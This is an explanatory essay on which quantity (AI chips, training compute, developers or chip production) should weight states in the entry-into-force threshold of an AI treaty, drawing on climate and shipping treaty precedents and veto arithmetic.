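# Which quantity should weight states when an AI treaty enters into force?

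## What is a weighted entry-into-force threshold, and why does the quantity matter?

A weighted entry-into-force threshold is a treaty clause that makes the treaty binding only once the states that have ratified it together hold a set share of some quantity. Climate treaties have used greenhouse-gas emissions, and shipping treaties have used the tonnage of merchant fleets. Drafters use such clauses to tie the start of a treaty to its members' share of the problem, because a treaty with a hundred small members can still have no effect on a problem that five large states cause.

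Governments and researchers have written several treaties and draft treaties on artificial intelligence, but none of the published ones appears to use a weighted threshold. A drafter who wanted one for advanced AI would have to decide what to count. The drafter could count the AI chips installed in a state, the computation used in its largest training runs, the number of leading developers headquartered there, or the output of its chip factories. The choice determines which governments can prevent the treaty from taking effect.

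### From signature to entry into force

Negotiators first settle the text of a treaty, a step that WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, calls adoption in its glossary of treaty terms. An international conference adopts a text by a vote of two thirds of the states present, unless the same majority has agreed on a different rule. Adoption creates no duty to comply, and in most large treaties neither does signature, which shows that a government supports the text and means to seek approval for it at home. The duty comes from ratification, a state's formal consent, which a government usually gives after its parliament has voted. Nyinevi and Osei (2026), in *Symposium VII*, quote the general rule from Article 11 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets states express consent by signature, exchange of instruments, ratification, acceptance, approval or accession, or by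 any other means they agree on. Ratification, acceptance, approval and accession count equally toward a threshold, since each adds one state to the tally.

A treaty enters into force when it starts to bind the states that have ratified it, and no others. A state that ratifies early accepts rules that do not yet apply. How long it waits for others to join depends on a condition in the treaty's closing articles, which is usually one of three kinds. Many treaties require a set number of ratifications, from any states. Some require particular states to ratify. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, could not enter into force until the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and forty other states had ratified it. Others require ratification by states that together account for a set share of some quantity, and often by a minimum number of states as well.

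The wait matters more than usual with AI because a state that restrains its own developers while its rivals carry on may lose its lead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They think that if the two countries made an agreement without wider enforcement, the next closest developer would catch up, probably within a couple of years. These are rough guesses, but a government that believes anything like them will not want its obligations to start before those of its competitors.

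### The share formula, and who can block a treaty

Write qᵢ for the amount of the weighting quantity that state *i* holds, and Q for the total across all states counted. The state's share is

sᵢ = qᵢ / Q

and the treaty enters into force once the shares of the states that have ratified add up to at least T, the threshold. If there is also a minimum number of states, N, the ratifiers have to meet both conditions.

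Now suppose that every state except *i* ratifies. Their shares add up to 1 − sᵢ. If that sum falls short of T, the treaty cannot start without state *i*, however enthusiastic the rest of the world may be. State *i* is then indispensable, and the test for it is

T > 1 − sᵢ

or, turned round, sᵢ > 1 − T. At a threshold of 55% a state needs more than 45% of the quantity to hold this veto. At 75% it needs more than 25%, and at 90% a mere tenth is almost enough. The same arithmetic covers groups: several states that stay out together block the treaty if their combined share exceeds 1 − T.

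Suppose that three invented countries, Arden, Borland and Corvia, have the world's entire AI industry. Of the world's ten million AI chips, Arden has seven million (70%), Borland one million (10%) and Corvia two million (20%). If the treaty needs ratification by states with 55% of the chips, it cannot enter into force without Arden. Arden could even bring it into force alone, unless the treaty also required a minimum number of states. But Borland has most of the chip factories, and the world's 25 leading AI developers are spread fairly evenly, with ten in Arden, eight in Borland and seven in Corvia.

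| Quantity counted | Arden | Borland | Corvia | Indispensable at T = 55% | Indispensable at T = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips installed | 70% | 10% | 20% | Arden | Arden |
| Chips manufactured | 30% | 60% | 10% | Borland | Arden and Borland |
| Leading developers | 40% | 32% | 28% | nobody | all three |

Every row covers the same three countries. At a 55% threshold, Arden has a veto if the treaty counts installed chips, and Borland has it if the treaty counts factories. Developers are spread evenly across the three countries, so if the treaty counts them, any two countries can bring it into force at 55% and none has a veto. At 75%, counting developers gives all three a veto. The quantity and the threshold therefore have to be chosen together.

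The formula also depends on two less visible choices. One is the attribution rule, which decides whether a state gets credit for chips on its soil, chips its companies own, or chips its companies use. If three million of the chips in Arden belong to a firm from Borland, Arden still has 70% by location, but by ownership Arden, Borland and Corvia have 40, 40 and 20%. At a threshold of 55%, Arden then loses its veto even though no chips have moved. The other choice is which states to count in the total, Q. If Arden refuses to take part in the talks and the drafters leave it out of Q, Corvia's two million chips become two thirds of the total. Corvia is then the indispensable state, and the treaty covers less than a third of the world's chips.

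### Chips, training runs and FLOP

The processors at issue are accelerators, or AI chips, built for the many multiplications that AI models need. Graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia are the best-known kind. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a model treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence, sets one H100-equivalent at 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. A training run is the computation that sets or adjusts a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine what it does with an input. A run's size is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that the chips perform.

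A stock of chips is measured by its speed and a training run by its total computation, so dividing the total by the speed gives the time the run would take. Sixteen H100s, which cost roughly half a million dollars in 2025, would need about two years at full speed to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten thousand would need a little over a day. Real runs take longer because chips never work at full speed throughout. The If Anyone Builds It draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP but exempts clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents from registration, because a banned run on so few chips would take impractically long. For comparison, the *Summary* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, cites an estimate that about 30 models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as of 2025, beginning with GPT-4.

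A country can have many chips but no large training runs if its data centres are used to answer users' requests. A country with neither can still be essential to the chip supply. MIRI notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips, that the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates them, and that TSMC's most advanced machines come from a single Dutch company, ASML.

### Four tests for a weighting quantity

Relevance to risk comes first, so a state's weight should track its share of the activity that the treaty limits. The If Anyone Builds It draft bans large training runs (Article IV), requires chip clusters to be moved into declared facilities (Article V), provides for monitoring of chip factories (Article VI) and restricts research into better training methods (Article VIII), but it notes that separate treaties would probably cover different parts. If so, there would be reason to use a different quantity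 in each. Training compute suits a treaty on training runs, and factory output suits one on chip production. Hardware measures fit research restrictions badly, since a more efficient algorithm may depend more on a small group of talented people than on a data centre. A count of developers is probably the closest measure for a treaty on research.

A quantity can also become less relevant over time. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposes limits in FLOP but calls them "imperfect proxies" for what a model can do, and expects dangerous systems to need less computation as algorithms improve. A state with 3% of the world's compute may therefore become able to build a dangerous system within a few years of the negotiation, even if its share stays the same.

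Stability of the shares matters because ratification takes years, and a government wants to know at the start who will be able to block the treaty at the end. If Corvia builds ten million more chips while the other states' stocks stay the same, its share of the world's stock rises from 20% to 60%, and at a threshold of 55% the veto passes from Arden to Corvia. Drafters can prevent this by freezing the figures at a base date, but the weights then become outdated, and a treaty could enter into force with the support of states whose actual shares have since shrunk.

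A quantity is measurable if someone can establish figures that governments accept even when they distrust each other. This is harder for a threshold than for the treaty's ordinary rules, because the figures are needed before the treaty enters into force. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, parties hand over a register of their chip clusters, with locations, types and serial numbers where available, within 120 days after entry into force, so a weighted threshold could not use that register. It would need outside estimates or voluntary declarations, and calculating the total Q would require them for every state counted, including those that don't intend to join.

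Definitions of FLOP also differ. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. The newer If Anyone Builds It draft converts the total to 16-bit operations, also counts all operations in whatever format the developer used, and takes the higher figure. Developers do much of their training in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, so a run's size can be clear under the draft's definition but arguable under Miotti's.

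The last test is acceptability, meaning how much major powers would support or resist a quantity. Arden would favour counting installed chips and Borland would favour counting factories, because those measures would give them vetoes. A state with a veto can also ask for concessions in return for ratifying. Most countries have so little AI capacity under any of the four measures that their ratifications would add little to the total. Only a required minimum number of ratifying states would give them a say over when the treaty enters into force.

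Acceptability and relevance conflict. The more closely a quantity tracks the risk, the more surely it gives a veto to the states with the most to lose from restraint. One objection is that the main sources of the danger could then keep the treaty from entering into force indefinitely. This objection is weak for a cap on training runs, which would achieve little without those states and, if it started early, would bind only the states that matter least. It is much stronger for a treaty whose members would gain from cooperating among themselves.

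### What existing AI treaties and drafts do

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 European states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature on 5 September 2024. According to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after three more months have passed.

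The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is not in force. The Council of Europe announced that the European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the convention still listed that as the only ratification among 21 signatories. The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so all three required member-state ratifications were missing. Even if the remaining governments had ratified the next day, the three-month wait would have delayed entry into force until February 2027.

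Such a rule has little to do with AI capacity. Ratification by San Marino, Andorra, Liechtenstein, Iceland and Uruguay, all of which have signed, would be enough to bring the convention into force. Ratification by the United States, Japan, Canada, Israel and Uruguay, which have also signed, would not, because none of them belongs to the Council of Europe. This is defensible for a human rights convention, because a government can protect its own residents from abusive uses of AI whatever its neighbours do, and gains little by waiting for them. But the rule would work badly for a treaty in which each state's restraint depends on the restraint of its rivals.

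China has sponsored a different kind of agreement. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records that representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that Chinese lawmakers voted to ratify it on 6 November. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first to ratify and that the organisation had 38 founding members (quoted in 曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). The difference between 38 founding members and one early ratification shows that signing the agreement is separate from consenting to be bound by it. None of these three official accounts gives the number or kind of ratifications that the agreement needs to enter into force.

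WAICO's membership illustrates how much depends on the quantity. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European standardisation project in China, reports a Chinese estimate that the first 37 members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population, and adds that most of them still have limited technological capabilities. The group would come close to a threshold of one half if states were weighted by population, but nearly all of its weight would come from China if they were weighted by chips or training compute. Population may well be the more sensible choice for WAICO itself, which mainly aims to help developing countries build AI capacity.

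Researchers wrote the texts that would restrain advanced AI, and they gave much less thought to the entry-into-force trigger than to the technical limits. Miotti's draft, a Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, would enter into force 60 days after any two states had ratified it. The advantage is that annual review conferences, and talks on an agency to enforce the treaty, could begin while the larger powers were still deciding whether to join. But until more states joined, the ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP would bind only those two, which might not be doing any such training.

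If Anyone Builds It offers a draft treaty of fifteen articles but no condition for entry into force, even though the 120-day deadline for registering chips and the three-year deadline for a review conference both run from that date. The omission is odd because the draft distinguishes between states elsewhere. It reserves five of the fifteen seats on its executive council for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and it divides the budget according to a scale derived from the UN's. The condition would also matter more here than in most treaties, because parties would by default refuse to sell AI chips to non-parties and, as a last resort, could use cyber operations or military force against a superintelligence project in any state, party or not. If the treaty required only a few ratifications, a handful of governments could claim that authority over everyone else. A threshold of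 75% of the world's chips would at least guarantee that the holdouts had no more than a quarter of them on the day the treaty began.

Scher and colleagues avoid most of this by starting small. Their agreement puts the United States and China at the head of a coalition and makes them the first two members of its executive council, on the grounds that they host most frontier development and that a small body can change the rules quickly. MIRI describes the same text as a bilateral agreement that other nations join later, and its summary of the fifteen articles mentions no condition for entry into force. A pact between two states hardly needs one, since it starts when both have consented. In effect, the agreement uses a list of named states, with only two on it. This works as long as nobody else can build what the two have agreed not to build, which Scher and colleagues estimate may be a couple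 of years. A treaty meant to last longer has to bring in more states, and its drafters must either name them or find something to count.

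## What have earlier treaties counted, and how well did it work?

Drafters of environmental and shipping treaties have been choosing quantities to count since at least the early 1970s. They have counted greenhouse gases, ozone-destroying chemicals, merchant fleets, cargo and fishing boats. The table lists seven of these treaties.

| Treaty | Quantity that ratifiers must hold | Minimum number of states | Adopted | In force |
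|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | two thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals in 1986 | 11 | 1987 | 1989 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55% of industrialised parties' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 | 55 | 1997 | 2005 |
| Paris Agreement | 55% of world greenhouse-gas emissions | 55 | 2015 | 2016 |
| MARPOL (pollution from ships) | 50% of world merchant tonnage | 15 | 1973 | 1983 |
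| Ballast Water Management Convention | 35% of world merchant tonnage | 30 | 2004 | 2017 |
| Hazardous and Noxious Substances Protocol | 40 million tonnes of contributing cargo | 12 | 2010 | due November 2027 |
| Cape Town Agreement (fishing vessel safety) | 3,600 fishing vessels | 22 | 2012 | due February 2027 |

### Emissions and ozone-destroying chemicals

The Montreal Protocol restricts chemicals, such as chlorofluorocarbons, that destroy the ozone layer. Under UNEP's *Article 16*, the protocol would enter into force on 1 January 1989 if two conditions had been met. At least eleven states or regional organisations, representing two thirds of "1986 estimated global consumption" of these chemicals, had to have ratified it, and its parent convention had to have met its own condition for entry into force. Otherwise, the protocol would enter into force 90 days after both conditions were met.

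The treaty text from Britain's foreign ministry, FCDO (1990), defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country that made 100 tonnes, imported 10 and exported 60 consumed 50. The formula gave weight to countries that used the chemicals, so a country that made them only for export had no weight.

The same text also limits each party's later consumption of the main group of chemicals to its 1986 level. The 1986 figure therefore set both a state's weight in the threshold and its first obligation, which is probably why the drafters chose it. But a government that exaggerated its 1986 consumption would have gained both more influence over when the treaty took effect and a looser limit afterwards.

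The protocol started on schedule. Ratifiers had met all the conditions by 1 January 1989, less than sixteen months after adoption, according to a footnote in the UN Treaty Series copy on the Omani legal site Qanoon. The target date may have helped by giving governments a deadline, which most treaties lack.

Kyoto's clause is similar but uses a narrower total. The protocol set emission limits for industrialised countries, which the UN climate convention lists in its Annex I. According to the UN Treaty Collection's *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, it needed ratification by 55 parties to that convention to enter into force, including Annex I parties responsible for at least 55% of the group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Ratification by other countries counted only toward the number of parties. This made sense because a total covering every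 country would have included emissions that the protocol did not limit.

UNFCCC's country page, *China*, classes China as a non-Annex I party and dates its ratification of Kyoto to 30 August 2002. Because the narrower total left out the emissions of non-Annex I parties, China's ratification raised the headcount by one but didn't change the percentage. The narrower total also raised the share of every industrialised country, just as leaving out Arden did for Corvia in the earlier example.

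Russia benefited most. According to UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact*, Russia had 17% of the counted emissions, and its ratification became vital after President George W. Bush withdrew American support in 2001. A share of 17% is nowhere near a veto by the ordinary test, which at a 55% threshold takes more than 45%. But that test assumes that every other state ratifies. If some states have already refused, and their combined share is h, then state *i* is indispensable when

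sᵢ > 1 − T − h

When the threshold is 55%, a state with 17% can block entry into force once the other holdouts have more than 28%. The United States alone had more than that, so its decision to stay out gave Russia a veto. Russia's ratification reached the UN on 18 November 2004 and started a 90-day countdown, according to a climate secretariat press release carried by the New Zealand news site Scoop (Scoop's *Kyoto Protocol to enter into force 16 February 2005* (2004)). The protocol then bound 128 parties, more than seven years after its adoption, but the United States never joined.

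Kyoto's negotiators worked from one set of emissions figures, so disputed data did not cause the protocol's long wait to enter into force. An edition of the *Kyoto Protocol* from Brazil's science ministry (MCTIC) lists a table of Annex I countries' 1990 emissions "for the purposes of Article 25" among the documents that accompany the protocol but are not part of it.

Negotiators kept both 55s for the Paris Agreement but based the percentage on global emissions. Article 21 requires 55 parties that account for an estimated 55% of the world's greenhouse-gas emissions, so China's ratification on 3 September 2016 counted toward the percentage as well as the number of parties. The agreement entered into force on 4 November 2016, less than eleven months after its adoption.

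The Paris Agreement used rough figures. The official table, UNFCCC's *Information provided in accordance with paragraph 104 of decision 1/CP.21*, lists the latest emissions figure each state had submitted by 12 December 2015, the day of adoption. Albania's dated from 2000, Angola's from 2005, Argentina's from 2010 and Andorra's from 2011. A statistician would object to adding figures from different years, but every government knew its share from the first day. The table was also used only for entry into force, so states had little to gain by disputing figures that would never limit their emissions.

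The wider total doesn't fully explain the speed, because ratifying Paris also committed states to much less than ratifying Kyoto did. Under Article 3 of the agreement, in the official text from the UK government, each government chooses its own target, called a "nationally determined contribution". A threshold also doesn't keep states in a treaty. When the United States later left the Paris Agreement, the agreement stayed in force, because the threshold in Article 21 applies only to entry into force.

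### Merchant tonnage

Shipping treaties have usually counted fleets. MARPOL's entry-into-force clause, reproduced in *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* from the legal publisher i-law, required 15 states to join whose merchant fleets together made up at least half of the world's gross tonnage, a measure of ship size. A state's fleet here means the ships on its register, which fly its flag.

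MARPOL counts registered tonnage because it measures how much shipping the members could regulate through their own registers. The flag state can punish a violation under its own law, and so can the party in whose jurisdiction it happens, according to IMO (2008), a report by the secretariat of the International Maritime Organization (the UN's shipping agency). A high threshold probably also appealed because owners can change flags, and the more tonnage the treaty covers, the fewer registers there are outside it for them to move to.

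Governments adopted MARPOL in November 1973, but it had still not entered into force by 1978. IMO's *History of MARPOL* recounts that governments absorbed it into a new protocol after a series of tanker accidents. The combined treaty entered into force in October 1983 and now applies to 99% of the world's merchant tonnage, according to IMO's *Pollution Prevention*.

Three of MARPOL's original annexes were optional, and each had to reach the same 15 states and 50% of tonnage separately. The rules on garbage entered into force in December 1988, those on packaged harmful substances in July 1992, and those on sewage in September 2003, nearly thirty years after their adoption. The quantity and threshold were the same for all three, so they can't explain why the waits differed so much. A more likely cause is that governments accepted some rules more readily than others. Likewise, in the table at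 the start of this section, treaties that count emissions or chemicals seem to have entered into force much faster than those that count ships, but the quantity counted may not be the reason.

MARPOL has continued to use tonnage since it entered into force in 1983, because the treaty also weights votes on amendments. A change to one of its articles needs acceptance by two thirds of the parties, which together must have half of the world's tonnage. Parties with half the tonnage can also block a change to a technical appendix. An AI treaty whose limits needed frequent revision could also use its weighting quantity for amendments, in which case the choice of quantity would matter long after entry into force.

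The Ballast Water Management Convention aims to stop ships from carrying invasive species in the water they take on for balance. It required 30 states, twice as many as MARPOL, but only 35% of tonnage. In November 2015, Morocco, Indonesia and Ghana ratified it and brought the number of states to 47, but nobody could tell whether the 47 together had 35% of tonnage.

IMO (2015) describes the confusion. A private company, IHS Maritime & Trade, supplied the agency with tonnage figures twice a year, one set for treaties and one for calculating members' dues. The dues figures, which came out in December, suggested that the convention might have narrowly passed its threshold. Seatrade Maritime, a trade publication, reported that the margin could be as low as 0.02 to 0.03%. Some of the data was unverified, and between June and November some parties had gained tonnage while others lost it. The secretary-general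 ordered a full check.

IMO's *Insufficient tonnage to trigger entry into force despite recent ratifications* put the 47 states' share of tonnage at 34.56% at most, below the 35% threshold. If the provisional total was 35.02 or 35.03%, the error was at least fifteen times as large as the margin above the threshold. Finland's accession in September 2016 raised the total to 35.1441%, according to IMO (2016), and the convention entered into force a year later. It would have done so more than nine months earlier if the November ratifications had been enough.

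### Flags of convenience

The more serious objection to tonnage is that it counts ships by where they are registered, and many registries accept foreign-owned ships on easy terms. Critics call their flags "flags of convenience". *Maritime and other transport* (2026), from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, puts the world fleet's carrying capacity at 2.5 billion deadweight tons on 1 January 2026. Liberia's register had 447 million of these tons (about 18%), Panama's 350 million (about 14%) and the Marshall Islands' 318 million (about 13%). Treaty clauses use gross tonnage rather than deadweight, so the shares that count for a treaty would differ somewhat.

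Greek companies own the most shipping, at 397 million deadweight tons, followed by Chinese companies with 377 million and Japanese companies with 243 million. A treaty that weighted states by ship ownership rather than registration would give Greece about 16% of the total weight and China about 15%, while Liberia would probably have very little.

The three big registries together hold 45% of the tonnage, so they could meet the Ballast Water Convention's tonnage condition on their own, though they would need 27 more states to reach the required number of states. Their share is slightly too small to block a treaty with MARPOL's 50% clause. If the registers of Singapore and Hong Kong stayed out too, the five would hold 58%, and such a treaty couldn't enter into force.

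Registrations also move between countries more easily than shipowners do. UNCTAD notes that Liberia's register has grown especially fast since 2018, while Panama's has stayed fairly stable. *Big Three* (2026), in the trade magazine The Maritime Executive, gives slightly older shares of 17.4% for Liberia and 15.2% for Panama. Some registrations are not genuine, and UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) mentions IMO work on registration guidelines, partly in response to fraud.

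### Contributing cargo

The Hazardous and Noxious Substances (HNS) Convention of 1996, revised by a 2010 protocol, provides for compensation for damage from dangerous cargo at sea. Companies that receive such cargo will have to pay into a fund that covers part of the compensation. To enter into force, the convention needs twelve states, four of them with sizeable merchant fleets, and at least 40 million tonnes of "contributing cargo" received in those states during the preceding calendar year, according to IMO's *Fulfilment of requirements for the entry into force* (2026).

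This quantity measures whether the fund would have enough contributors, and has little to do with who causes spills. A bill of 80 million dollars comes to two dollars a tonne if members receive 40 million tonnes, but twenty dollars a tonne if they receive only 4 million. Without a minimum, companies in the first few member states could have faced very high levies.

Reporting was the weak point. Few of the states that ratified the 1996 version submitted the cargo figures it required, so nobody could establish how close it was to entering into force. The 2010 Protocol made the figures a condition of ratification and required new ones every year. Governments still had a reason to delay, because each tonne they reported could expose a domestic company to a levy.

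Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden ratified the protocol together in April 2026 and reported 27,843,245 tonnes for 2025 (IMO, *HNS.2/Circ.17*, 2026). The eight earlier members had received more than 22 million tonnes in 2024, so it was fairly clear that the total would pass 40 million. But the eight had not yet submitted their 2025 reports, and IMO (2026) explained that it could assess them only after 31 May. Once all twelve states had reported, HNS Convention (2026), the treaty's official website, announced that the total was 49,484,117 tonnes and that the protocol will enter into force on 29 November 2027, more than seventeen years after its adoption.

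IMO's breakdown by state shows that either the Netherlands or Belgium could have held up the treaty. The total would have been 38.0 million tonnes without the Netherlands and 39.8 million without Belgium, both below the threshold. Slovakia received no contributing cargo, but its ratification was just as necessary because the clause required twelve states and exactly twelve had ratified.

The same breakdown shows how much a state's share can depend on which cargo is counted. The threshold counts only cargo for the fund's general account, which excludes oil and gas. Belgium has 20% of the twelve states' general cargo and France 8%. If the clause had counted oil instead, Belgium would have had 5% and France 18%.

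### Fishing vessels

The Cape Town Agreement sets safety standards for fishing vessels at least 24 metres long. According to IMO's *Fulfilment of requirements for entry into force* (2026), its entry into force requires 22 states that together have at least 3,600 such vessels operating on the high seas. The vessel minimum is meant to ensure that fishing nations are adequately represented in the agreement, according to *How the Cape Town Agreement Can Improve Commercial Fishing Safety* (2022), a guide from the American nonprofit The Pew Charitable Trusts.

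Argentina's accession on 24 February 2026 added 467 vessels and took the total from 3,287 to 3,754. The agreement has therefore met its condition and will enter into force on 24 February 2027. Its two predecessors, from 1977 and 1993, never entered into force (IMO, 2026).

A count of boats is easy to understand, but it counts a 24-metre trawler the same as a factory ship four times as long. It also depends on what governments declare. The Pew Charitable Trusts call the declaration "purely an administrative formality", so a state takes on no extra duties by declaring more boats. A government that wants the agreement to start has a mild incentive to count generously, while an indifferent government has no particular reason to count at all.

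The number is also low. IMO cites an estimate of more than 45,000 fishing vessels of 24 metres or more worldwide, and 3,754 is about 8% of that. This somewhat understates the share, because the clause leaves out boats that stay in coastal waters. The 28 members include Japan, South Korea, Spain and Peru, but the treaty met a threshold meant to bring in fishing nations without China, which has the world's largest distant-water fishing fleet.

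Both this clause and the HNS clause use a fixed amount instead of a share. In the notation of the previous section, they add up qᵢ and ignore Q. The depositary (the body that collects ratifications) therefore doesn't have to estimate anything for states that haven't joined, which helps when those states are secretive. But the threshold gets easier to reach as the industry grows, even if no more states ratify.

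### Accurate figures and weak control

The Ballast Water total of 35.1441% may well have been correct to the last decimal as a measure of where ships were registered, but it showed little about who could change how they were run.

In 1960 the International Court of Justice had to decide how to measure the size of a state's merchant fleet. The founding convention of the IMO's predecessor reserved at least eight of the fourteen seats on its safety committee for "the largest ship-owning nations". Liberia ranked third and Panama eighth by registered tonnage, but the members elected neither. Some governments argued that a ship should count for a state only if it belonged to that state's nationals. By nine votes to five, the court ruled that the committee was improperly constituted and that registered tonnage was the right measure. ICJ's *Constitution of the Maritime Safety Committee of the Inter-Governmental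 Maritime Consultative Organization* (1960) gives as one reason that this measure was "practical, certain and capable of easy application".

The ruling makes sense for measurement, because a ship's registration is public, while its true owner may be hidden behind several shell companies. UNCTAD still leaves ships below 1,000 gross tons out of its ownership figures because it doesn't always know who owns them. But registration is also easy to change, for the same reasons that it is easy to count.

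One way to judge a quantity is to ask how the harm would change if a single state tightened its rules. If Liberia tightened its shipping rules, some owners would register their ships elsewhere and go on polluting the same seas, and Liberia's share of tonnage would shrink. If a country had banned the use of chlorofluorocarbons in 1988, its factories would have had to stop using them or move abroad, and moving a factory is much harder than re-registering a ship. Consumption therefore depended much more on what a government controlled than tonnage does.

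The right quantity also depends on the treaty's purpose. A compensation fund needs states that can collect money for it. The Netherlands can't do much about the condition of a distant chemical tanker under a foreign flag, but it can make a company in Rotterdam pay a levy on the cargo it receives. Contributing cargo would be a poor quantity for a treaty on ship design, for which shipbuilding would make more sense. Yards in China, South Korea and Japan completed 91% of new tonnage in 2025, according to UNCTAD, so weighting by construction would give those three countries nearly all the influence.

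Tonnage has served MARPOL well enough despite its weak link to ownership, partly because members don't have to rely on flag states for enforcement. Ships have to call at ports, where inspectors may detain any that pose an unreasonable threat to the marine environment, according to IMO's 2008 report. An AI treaty would lack this check because data centres don't travel between countries. If the treaty gave weight to states with little real control over the chips or the developers, other members would have fewer ways to compensate.

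### Lessons for the four tests

Montreal's approach of counting what the treaty restricts is the strongest on relevance. It supports using training compute for a cap on training runs, but drafters should then avoid using the same declared figure to set each state's allowance, because governments would have two reasons to inflate it. If the treaty needs something other than restraint from its members, such as money for an inspectorate, a different quantity may fit better, as it did for the HNS fund.

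The shipping cases show that a count can be unstable even when the quantity grows slowly. UNCTAD puts the world fleet's growth since 2014 at 2.7 to 4.2% a year, yet a few months of registration changes helped put the Ballast Water result in doubt. A quantity that grows many times faster would be much harder to handle if the count stayed open throughout ratification. Drafters can fix the figures at a reference date, as they did for Montreal, Kyoto and Paris, or keep updating them. A fixed amount, such as Cape Town's 3,600 vessels, would be a bad choice for anything that grows quickly. If a treaty required a number of AI chips equal to half the world's stock and the stock then doubled, that number would be only a quarter of it.

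For measurability, agreement on a source seems to matter more than precision. The Montreal and Paris clauses both use the word "estimated", and the Paris table mixed figures from different years without causing a long delay. The Ballast Water Convention had much better data but ran into trouble because two sets of figures were in circulation and the total was very close to the threshold. It also helps if governments that declare more have to pay more. Higher IMO dues discourage states from exaggerating their merchant fleets, although the threat of levies gave HNS members a reason to declare too little. If an AI treaty relied on governments' own figures, its negotiators would need to decide whether over-reporting or under-reporting worried them more.

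The precedents are least helpful on acceptability. Kyoto's threshold was low enough for the treaty to enter into force without the United States, and therefore without limiting American emissions. European or Japanese cuts still helped the climate, but a pause in AI development would do less good without the leading developer. Liberia's willingness to take the dispute over its weight to an international court also suggests that governments will fight as hard over the rules for attributing a quantity to states as over the choice of quantity. All seven treaties counted things that governments or companies already recorded for commercial or environmental reasons. None required a great power to reveal the size of something it regarded as a military asset, which is how the United States and China may come to see their largest data centres.

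## Should states be weighted by the AI accelerators installed in them?

Installed AI chips are the closest equivalent to merchant tonnage for an AI treaty. Drafters would weight each state by its share of the world's installed stock, meaning the total capacity of the accelerators in place on a given date. One clear advantage over ships is that owners can't move chips to another country just by re-registering them. But chips vary enormously in speed, companies often use chips owned by foreign companies, and smugglers have carried large numbers across borders.

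### Adding up unlike chips

Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on the AI industry, converts chips to H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the same figure for the H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report on smuggling, converts a batch of 400 of Nvidia's older A100s into 126 H100e, or just under a third of an H100e each.

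On Epoch AI's figures, counting chips without converting them to computing power would nearly double China's weight. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on those figures, puts China's share of the world's AI chips at about 18% by number but only about 10% by computing power. Chinese companies rely more on weaker chips, partly because of American export controls. On these figures, the average chip in China has about half the power of the average chip elsewhere.

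Totals also depend on the number format used to measure a chip's speed. A chip can store each number in 16 bits or, less precisely, in 8, and an H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. The If Anyone Builds It draft defines its H100-equivalent by 16-bit speed, while Epoch AI uses 8-bit speed. The two definitions agree for any chip that also doubles its speed with 8-bit numbers. For chips with no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI divides their 16-bit speed by the H100's 8-bit speed, which gives them about half the weight they would have under the draft's definition.

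Suppose that Arden has a million H100s, Corvia has a million chips that match the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic but have no 8-bit mode, and no other country has any. On a 16-bit scale, the world has 2 million H100e and each country has half. On an 8-bit scale, Corvia's chips count as only 500,000 H100e, so the world total falls to 1.5 million and the shares become 67% for Arden and 33% for Corvia. At a 55% threshold, both countries have a veto on the 16-bit scale, but only Arden has one on the 8-bit scale.

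Eight-bit speed is probably the better choice at present because, as Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* notes, AI developers have been moving to lower-precision formats. They may have moved to another format by the time the last state ratifies. A treaty could avoid reopening the question by fixing one conversion factor for each chip model in an annex.

Arithmetic speed also leaves out memory and the connections between chips, which matter a great deal for running models. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* uses an index that includes both, and finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. States with newer chips would presumably gain weight under such an index. H100-equivalents also reflect rated speeds, which a chip may not reach in practice. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*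 (2026) cautions that this may be true of Huawei's chips, which have overtaken Nvidia's as the main source of AI computing power in China. If Huawei's chips fall further short of their ratings than Nvidia's do, converting to H100-equivalents overstates China's share.

### Where the chips have gone

The best public estimate of chips by country is Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, from October 2026. It puts 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 in the United States, about 10% in China (including the chips China makes itself), and about 18% in all other countries.

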